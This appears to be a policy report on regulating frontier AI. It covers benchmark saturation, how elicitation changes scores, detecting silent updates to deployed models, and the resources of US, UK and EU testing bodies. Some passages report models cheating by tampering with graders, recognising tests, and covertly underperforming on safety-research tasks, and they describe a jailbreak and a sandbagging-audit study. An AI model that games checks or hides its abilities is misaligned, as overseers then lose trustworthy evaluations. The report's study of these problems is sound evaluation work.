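Scores on individual benchmarks have risen very fast. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8% on the full set when Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, so part of the rise comes from the test conditions. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues published the test in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 thirteen months later.

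At this pace, the best models soon approach the maximum score on a benchmark. As a rough estimate from the slopes in Epoch AI's statistical model, an AI model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they cover that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. If a regulator takes a year to commission a test, the best models could be close to the maximum score by the time it is delivered. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC-AGI series, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. ExploitBench therefore can't measure any further improvement in hacking.

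Benchmarks can also become unreliable before models reach the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, was for a time the standard test of coding. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful, according to Epoch AI's page on it. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so no single adjustment can correct the old results. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had a marking error rate of 43%, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, so a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57%.

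A regulator can't easily maintain a consistent time series once models score near the maximum on a benchmark. Suppose it has tested every major model on one benchmark for two years when this happens. If it keeps using that benchmark, progress will seem to stop. If it switches to a harder one, scores will drop, and it can't tell how much a new model has improved on an old one. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, now has an official refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, but that score can't be compared directly with scores on the original.

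The remedy is to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, which gives the overlap that Epoch AI's method needs. This requires access to old snapshots. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it did not retest any model from before 2023. It carried over the earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and its comparison of the two series gave the same long-run doubling time of 196 days. METR could publish this check, but a regulator whose old snapshots had been withdrawn would have to guess how the new test affected the trend. It would therefore benefit from requiring developers to keep superseded models available for testing.

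Longer tasks are expensive to build and calibrate. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set before the November update were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. AISI's hacking tasks take at most 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. METR's newer set has longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

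### One model, many scores

Besides comparing models, testers can run the same model under different conditions, which shows how far its score understates what a determined user could get from it.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues gathered the early evidence in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They looked at better prompts, tools, software that runs a model as an agent, methods for choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning (a small amount of further training). For each, they worked out how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models, so applying them may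 add less today, but new techniques keep appearing.

Test scores still depend on the tools and computing power a model can use. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 24.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 35.2% when it could run code and search the web. GPT-5 Pro, which uses more computing power on each question, scored 30.7% without tools and 42.0% with them. A regulator who saw only the 24.8% score would have underestimated the company's best result by about two-fifths.

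The effect of computing budget is clearest in hacking tests. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per task so that it can compare results over time. With this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, and success rates across the whole set were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that, because of the limit, its published figures understate what the models can do.

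In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI's researchers found that larger simulated attacks also went better with more spending. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed more money to get this gain, but no extra skill. This affects who a regulator should consider dangerous, because a criminal group or a state may be able to spend far more on one target than a testing institute can spend on one task.

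Further training can make a model much more capable in a short time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and, 25 days later, R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base. V3 scored 133 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scored 140. That seven-point gain is about what the best non-reasoning models were gaining in a year. Smaller updates can also raise capability. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview, then received a newer checkpoint, a snapshot from later in training. The newer checkpoint completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, including one that no model had completed before.

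Product names are therefore an unreliable guide to capability. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Instant scores 144, the standard GPT-5.5 scores 159 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 162. The gap between Instant and Pro is more than a year's progress at the frontier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149 in April 2026 and 155 after an August update, though only the date in its name changed. The margins of error for the two scores do not overlap.

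Scoring rules can change a result even when the model and its set-up stay the same. In June 2026, METR ran its software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating attempts counted as failures, METR's normal rule, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about 16 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

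The right scoring rule depends on what testers want to know. A model that gets its marks by tampering with the grader has not shown that it can write the software. But a regulator worried about hacking may care a lot that the model can find and exploit a weakness in the test. Testers should choose a rule before seeing the results, and publish how much the other rules would have changed them.

Testers often don't report conditions like these. Epoch AI has obtained scores that differ from other testers' for the same model and benchmark, but could not trace the exact causes because those testers had not stated their prompts or settings.

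### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Even when a tester gives a model every tool and a generous budget, the result depends on the model trying. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's had, so Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, could conclude little from its tests. This problem is worst for tests of what a model is inclined to do. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so recognising a test can't raise an honest capability score, but it could lower one if the model has a reason to do badly.

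In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing less. The shortfall was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved things like teaching models to evade monitoring, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

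These were research tasks, and a biological weapons test or a hacking exercise might produce a bigger gap or none at all. The result should still worry testers, because a few words about purpose cut the model's score by more than a third, and many dangerous-capability tests include plain statements of their purpose. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap, so finding no gap in one model is weak evidence that its successor will have none.

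It would also be easy to miss. By a standard calculation, a tester comparing two separate sets of items would need nearly 500 items under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%. Few tests of dangerous capabilities are that large. Giving the model the same items under both framings would reduce the number needed. Testers could vary the stated purpose as routinely as they vary prompts, and rely on the highest score.

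Further training on the task is a stronger remedy. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, some of which concealed their abilities, and another team try to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably. Better prompts did not dependably recover the missing performance, but training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task did. This training sometimes also improved models that were not concealing anything, so a higher score afterward does not prove concealment. That hardly matters to a regulator, which wants to know the full capability in either case. Testers do need permission to train the model, though, which an ordinary customer account often doesn't give them.

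### What a regulator can infer

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, measured under stated conditions. If a model completes a dangerous task, and the testers have ruled out cheating and leaked answers, then it can do the task, even if it fails in other set-ups. A failure is weaker evidence, because the same model might succeed in another set-up. A checked high score is therefore enough to justify action, but a low score can justify leaving a model alone only for a limited time, and only if the testers tried at least as hard as the people the regulator is worried about.

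Testers can put a number on "at least as hard" by reporting scores at several budgets and saying whether scores were still rising at the largest one. If they were, the real limit is higher than anything in the report. AISI does this for its simulated attacks, and says performance would probably improve beyond 100 million tokens. Scores that have levelled off are more reassuring, though a new tool could still raise them. A regulator could also set its threshold for action below the level it fears, with a margin as large as the recent gains from better elicitation in that area, which for hacking would have to be wide.

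Trends cannot replace testing a particular model. The index put Fable 5.2 only five points above GPT-6 Astra, but on the Remote Labor Index Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Astra about 21%. Even the order can change. In Lee's figures, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering. High general scores also do not guarantee competence at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

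Trends also break. Extending the pre-reasoning trend from September 2024 would have predicted an index value of about 144 for June 2026, but the actual record was 162. The break wasn't foreseeable from the earlier scores because it came from a new way of training models. Another break is possible, especially as METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic has sped up (covered in a later section).

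A trend alone is enough for a regulator to start preparing new tests. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every four or five months, a test whose longest task is 12 hours needs a replacement before the next few models arrive. Whoever builds it will need time to find experts and measure how long they take. But to decide whether a particular model is safe to leave in service, the regulator needs a test of that model as the public is using it.

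## Observation of deployed services: changes after release

In July 2023, a study that seemed to show ChatGPT getting worse drew wide attention. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions across eight tasks, with the randomness of the answers set low. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

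GPT-4's raw scores fell because in June it began putting quotation marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, though with only 50 problems some of that rise could be luck. GPT-4 was ignoring an instruction to give only the code, which could break a customer's software. But a regulator who used the raw scores to measure programming ability would have got the direction of the change wrong.

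The prime-number result is harder to interpret. The study's first version tested only primes. When the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the drop disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). A later version of the study used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a large drop. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The March snapshot did, but the June one just answered, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June one 51.0%, so most of the drop came from the instruction no longer working.

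Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, and concluded that it just needed slightly different prompts. This explanation fits the code results well. It is less certain for the prime-number results, because neither prompt Chen and colleagues compared got good answers from the June snapshot.

Changes in a model's behaviour can matter to a regulator even if its capability stays the same. Under a popular jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards), GPT-4 directly answered 78% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. An increase of that size would be a safety problem.

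OpenAI labelled both snapshots, so Chen and colleagues knew where to look for a change. A silent update has no label, and testers have to distinguish its effects from the ordinary randomness of a model's answers. When Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of the answers differed between runs for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one.

### How outsiders detect a change

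Outsiders can't see a model's weights, but they can check whether its current answers look as if they came from the same model as earlier ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that needs only ordinary customer access.

1. Choose a set of prompts and keep it fixed. Gao and colleagues used 25 scraps of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
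2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.
3. Put the same prompts to the current service, with the same settings.
4. Measure the gap between the two sets of answers.
5. Work out how large a gap chance could produce, and raise an alarm only if the real gap is larger.

To measure the gap, they count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

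gap = average matches within the reference + average matches within the new sample − 2 × average matches between the two

Suppose answers are 50 tokens long. Two answers from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, but two from different samples match at nine. The gap is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, the gap would be close to zero, but rarely exactly zero.

To estimate how large a gap chance alone can produce, a tester can pool all 500 answers, split them at random into two groups and measure the gap again. Repeating this a thousand times shows the usual range of gaps. If the tester raises an alarm only when the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, there will be a false alarm about 5% of the time when the model hasn't changed.

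Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run. The median detection rate was 77.4%. The test also often detected further training on computer code, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. This is useful because testers don't have to guess what a developer has changed.

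They then checked 31 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single company. All served versions of Llama, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights, some by as much as if the company had used another model. Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI, one of the nine companies checked, passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded it.

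Anyone can download Llama to use as a reference, but the developers of most leading models don't publish the weights. For those models, outsiders can only compare the service with its own past. They might learn that it has changed since their first sample, but not whether that sample came from the model that safety testers evaluated. A regulator that obtained a copy of the weights could compare the service with that copy instead. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares each answer from a service with about 100 answers from a local copy.

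False alarms add up when testing is continuous. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a regulator that checked 100 endpoints every day would get about one false alarm a day. It would need a stricter threshold, and would then miss more small changes.

### Where these tests fail

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method under harder conditions and found a much lower detection rate. The method caught quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. In larger models, when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, it detected quantization no more often than it raised false alarms. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

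Partial changes happen by accident too. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse in 2025, and that nobody detected them for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, below the share at which Cai and colleagues' test stopped working. The same year, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok three times. xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In cases like these, even an honest developer's records may not describe what users are getting.

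Some false alarms will also remain whatever the threshold, because the same weights can give different answers on different equipment. Cai and colleagues ran two open models on their own machines with the randomness turned off, and put 100 questions to them and to commercial services offering the same models. The outputs never matched exactly. A statistical test will correctly detect such a difference, but the difference may not affect what the model can do.

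Newer work addresses some of these gaps. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines relays, companies that pass customers' requests on to a model, and tries to estimate what share of the requests goes to a substitute model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) is about auditing how much reasoning effort a service applies. A developer could reduce a model's capability by cutting its computing budget, without changing its weights.

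### Watching continuously

Repeated benchmarking is expensive. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes. Some services return log probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token was, whereas an ordinary answer shows only the token the model picked. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token back, and record these numbers. Because the numbers vary from one request to the next, the researchers compare averages and use the same shuffling to judge whether a difference is real.

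Most services don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues' later method needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. With the randomness turned off, a model usually gives the same first token every time, but for these prompts either token may appear. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one of the two stops appearing. To find such prompts, the testers try random ones three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers to each of five prompts.

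The table compares the methods on models that the researchers had altered slightly. The detection score is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
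| Tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. The last row comes from a later trial on different models, so its comparison with the other rows is approximate. Still, at these prices a regulator could monitor every major endpoint for less than a day of an expert's time would cost.

Both studies also monitored deployed services. In one, Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to check 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. In the other, Chauvin and colleagues used tied prompts and found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year.

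In the earlier worked example, with four material changes a year, quarterly tests and a month's wait, a regulator would rely on an outdated result 55% of the time. At the two observed rates of change, the figure would be 16% or 38%. Neither is exactly the rate of material changes, because some of the observed changes were probably new hardware or software that didn't affect capability, and the methods can miss changes that don't affect the first token.

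The sample is also a poor guide to the most advanced models, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with published weights. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. That is reassuring, but by a standard calculation it is still compatible with each endpoint changing every two to three years. The result also doesn't cover ChatGPT itself, which may use different instructions and filters.

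Suspected changes have been hard to confirm. The log-probability researchers asked four companies about them. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The clearest confirmed case was one of the eight changes in the later study, which matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. The studies show that hosted models change fairly often, but not how many of those changes were silent updates that affected what users could do.

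Developers can also make monitoring harder. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter to ask for at least 16 tokens, which makes a one-token check more expensive. Some services also hide a model's reasoning, including the first token the model produces. A regulator with legal powers might require services to return log probabilities, a small demand compared with access to the weights.

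### The missing chain of custody

Besides detecting a change, a regulator needs to know which evaluation, if any, describes the system in use. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for a chain of custody at nine developers that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also examined seven hosts (services that run models for customers), including Amazon's and Microsoft's.

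A single rater scored the developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety reports. The rater used public documents and ordinary customer access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the developers again, so nobody knows how closely a second rater's scores would have matched.

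The average was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI got the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Developers did well on publishing information and badly on connecting it to the service:

| What an outsider would need | Developers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Version identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list showing which snapshot each general name leads to | 2 of 9 |
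| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to match a served response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 was a partial success. It names the released snapshot, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a sensible way to estimate what a model could do, but those figures don't describe the exact system on sale. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results.

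Change logs are only a partial remedy. Eight of the nine developers publish one, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four describe changes in how existing models behave (four in the paper's text, three in its scoring), and two identify changes that affect safety.

Customers' software sends requests to the name "deepseek-chat", and DeepSeek decides which model answers. Over 19 months the name covered ten documented releases, or about one every two months. If an auditor tested "deepseek-chat" and put only that name in the report, a customer using the same name a few months later would probably get a different model, even if the customer's own software had not changed. DeepSeek listed the updates in its release notes, so a regulator could work out from the test date which model the auditor had tested, but only if the report gave the date and the release notes were complete.

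An evaluation of a model on its developer's service may also not apply to the same model on another host, even if nobody has updated anything. Microsoft's service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, discloses the numerical precision of each model's stored weights.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose. They found that outsiders have to take a developer's word that its service is the system that was evaluated, which matters to regulators. The lack of public proof doesn't show that the two are different, and a low score doesn't show that the developer changed anything or hid a change. A developer could score zero on a question while keeping excellent internal records. Meta's service also had a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check.

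Existing technology could provide some of the missing proof. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. A safety report could give the hash of the system tested, and customers could compare it with the hash of the system they use, though they would have to trust the host to report the right one. Cai and colleagues suggest running models in a sealed part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is using. In their trial, this reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load and by about 15% with one request at a time. But they tested a small model on a single chip, and a full chain of custody would also have to cover filters, system prompts and routing.

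### Three triggers for action

Rules often require developers to act after a "material" or "substantial" change, terms whose legal meaning a later section covers. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing them with three triggers, each of which leads to a different duty:

- **Capability.** A developer would have to repeat the full evaluation if a change moved benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly altered which requests the model refuses, or introduced a new dangerous capability.
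- **Drift.** If the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shifted past a threshold, the developer would have to update its documentation.
- **Component.** A developer that changed a system prompt, filter, tool, routing rule or computing budget would have to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The capability trigger is the most important but also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to run tests after a change to find out whether more tests are needed. A light round of automated tests could serve as this first check. The component trigger is simple, but outsiders can't see most components, so it depends on developers reporting honestly. The drift trigger could help enforce the component trigger. If lightweight probes detect a shift on a day when the developer's log shows no change, the regulator can ask the developer to explain it. None of the three triggers would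 catch new techniques that users discover, so scheduled tests would still be necessary.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and warn that developers might optimise for the known tests while behaviour drifts in areas the tests don't cover. A developer could, for example, check each update against the official prompts and adjust it until the results stayed within the thresholds. Giving approved outsiders a private set of prompts or changing the prompts regularly would make this harder, though some prompts would have to stay the same to keep results comparable.

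Outsiders also need permission to run such tests. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which a cautious lawyer might read as covering some evaluations. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between competitors, and academics have monitored OpenAI's and xAI's services for months. The clauses therefore don't stop all outside testing, but they let a developer decide which testers to tolerate.

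Abraham and Bucknall therefore want a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test services in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. But a ban on commercial aims could exclude evaluators who work for a fee, including some that a regulator might want to hire. If testers had to give notice before they started, a dishonest developer could make sure their accounts got the genuine model, so notice should come after they have collected the answers.

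## Public records: the money, staff and access regulators have

Checking a deployed model for changes every hour can cost as little as a couple of dollars a year. Finding out what a change means takes specialists, who cost far more and need access to the model. Budgets, official documents and a lawsuit show roughly how much funding, staff and access the American, British and European bodies have.

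### Three bodies compared

The American government's testing institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. By that ratio, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about $80 million. The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but older documents use the name it had until recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

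Other sources give slightly different figures. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, put the operating budget at $15 million before the change of name. The $15 million may include money from elsewhere in government, but AISI would still have more than five times as much.

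The best-known staffing figure for the EU is 36 people. In July 2026, Stan applied it both to the AI Office's "evaluation unit" and to the unit that uses its new enforcement powers, which may not be the same group. The figure could therefore cover only testers, with lawyers and policy staff in addition, or everyone who enforces the rules on foundation models, in which case fewer than 36 are testers.

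The AI Office also buys outside help. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, divided into lots that mostly covered one kind of risk each. Contractors can build and run tests, but officials still have to decide what to test and what to do about the results.

| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | $10 million a year (November 2026) | About $80 million a year (implied, November 2026) | 36 people in one unit (July 2026) |
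| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By law, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Power to order changes | No | No | Yes |

AISI can therefore do much more testing than CAISSI, but it depends just as much on developers' goodwill. CAISSI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, published by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

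Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. Access after release lets testers test a model again when somebody discovers a new technique. But the agreements did not provide for publishing the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out.

### CAISSI's troubles

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The government fired the first within days of hiring them in April. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November the head of NIST was still also serving as CAISI's acting director.

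CAISSI has also become less open. On June 26, 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that CAISSI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. By November, ABC News reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

That is too sweeping. CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17, three weeks after the senator's letter. NIST also lists joint work with AISI, draft guidance open for public comment until February 2027, and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. But the three 2026 models on the list are all Chinese. Findings about the leading American models seem to be missing.

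CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of the information other regulators may be losing. According to the report, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with published weights when it came out in June. It was similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A regulator in Europe or California could use a comparison like this to decide what to test next. Such comparisons would be even more useful for new American models, which outsiders can't download and test themselves.

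CAISSI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Their anonymous accounts are weaker evidence than a published order. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the President could bring CAISSI more prominence, and perhaps more money.

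The argument about prominence is somewhat persuasive. Findings that never reach senior officials are unlikely to change anything, and CAISSI has only a small part in the federal testing scheme the White House set up in June. The argument about money is less so, because Congress sets the budget and members of both parties already wanted to raise it. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

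The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire, but withdrew both. The committee's senior Democrat would have supported the larger budget, according to FedScoop. CAISI may win more support in Congress by publishing good work than by moving closer to the White House, particularly if the move makes people trust its findings less.

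### Executive Order 14409

The federal scheme comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gives the most important decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

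Several agencies first develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The NSA director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. Developers don't have to take part, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

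The scheme gives testers an early look at some of the most capable models, but it tracks them poorly afterwards. The 30 days come before release, and the order does not provide for retesting after an update or when users find a new technique. The benchmarks also cover only hacking, so a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking could stay below the threshold.

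Thirty days is probably enough for one thorough round of tests, but it may not leave time for the developer to fix a problem and the government to check the fix. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks, and that developers could decline to participate. It also noted that the order provides no new money and does not make clear who should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks.

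The agencies completed a framework for carrying out the order, but the government did not publish it. People who attended or heard about White House meetings on August 4 described some of it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers would hand over models for storage in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would take part in the review.

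According to the same report, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This would help with the chain of custody, but outsiders can't check whether companies do it. Outsiders also don't know which models have gone through the process, so they can't tell from the lack of a public warning whether the government tested a model and found it acceptable.

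Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, filed a freedom of information request for the framework on August 7 and then sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In September it agreed to narrow its request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One of the records was the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Bot Mutiny is a little-known website, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

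Keeping the hacking benchmarks secret makes sense because developers could train models on published tests and criminals could learn which attacks work. Those reasons don't obviously apply to rules about who must be told what, how long a review lasts, or whether an updated model needs another review. Publishing those rules would let Congress and other regulators see what the scheme covers without revealing any test questions.

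The secrecy could also affect other countries. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose its early access to American models regardless of its budget, and much of its work depends on that access.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the scheme as voluntary "in name only". The government has shown that it can put pressure on developers in other ways. In June it banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a move that the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". Developers may therefore be reluctant to refuse a request for access. But informal pressure is a poor substitute for a legal power to inspect, because it depends on who is in office and gives developers no clear idea of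 what they must provide.

### Who checks the threshold?

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. No expert outside the process can catch a mistake. If the benchmarks missed an important hacking technique, for example, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and the government would not ask to see it.

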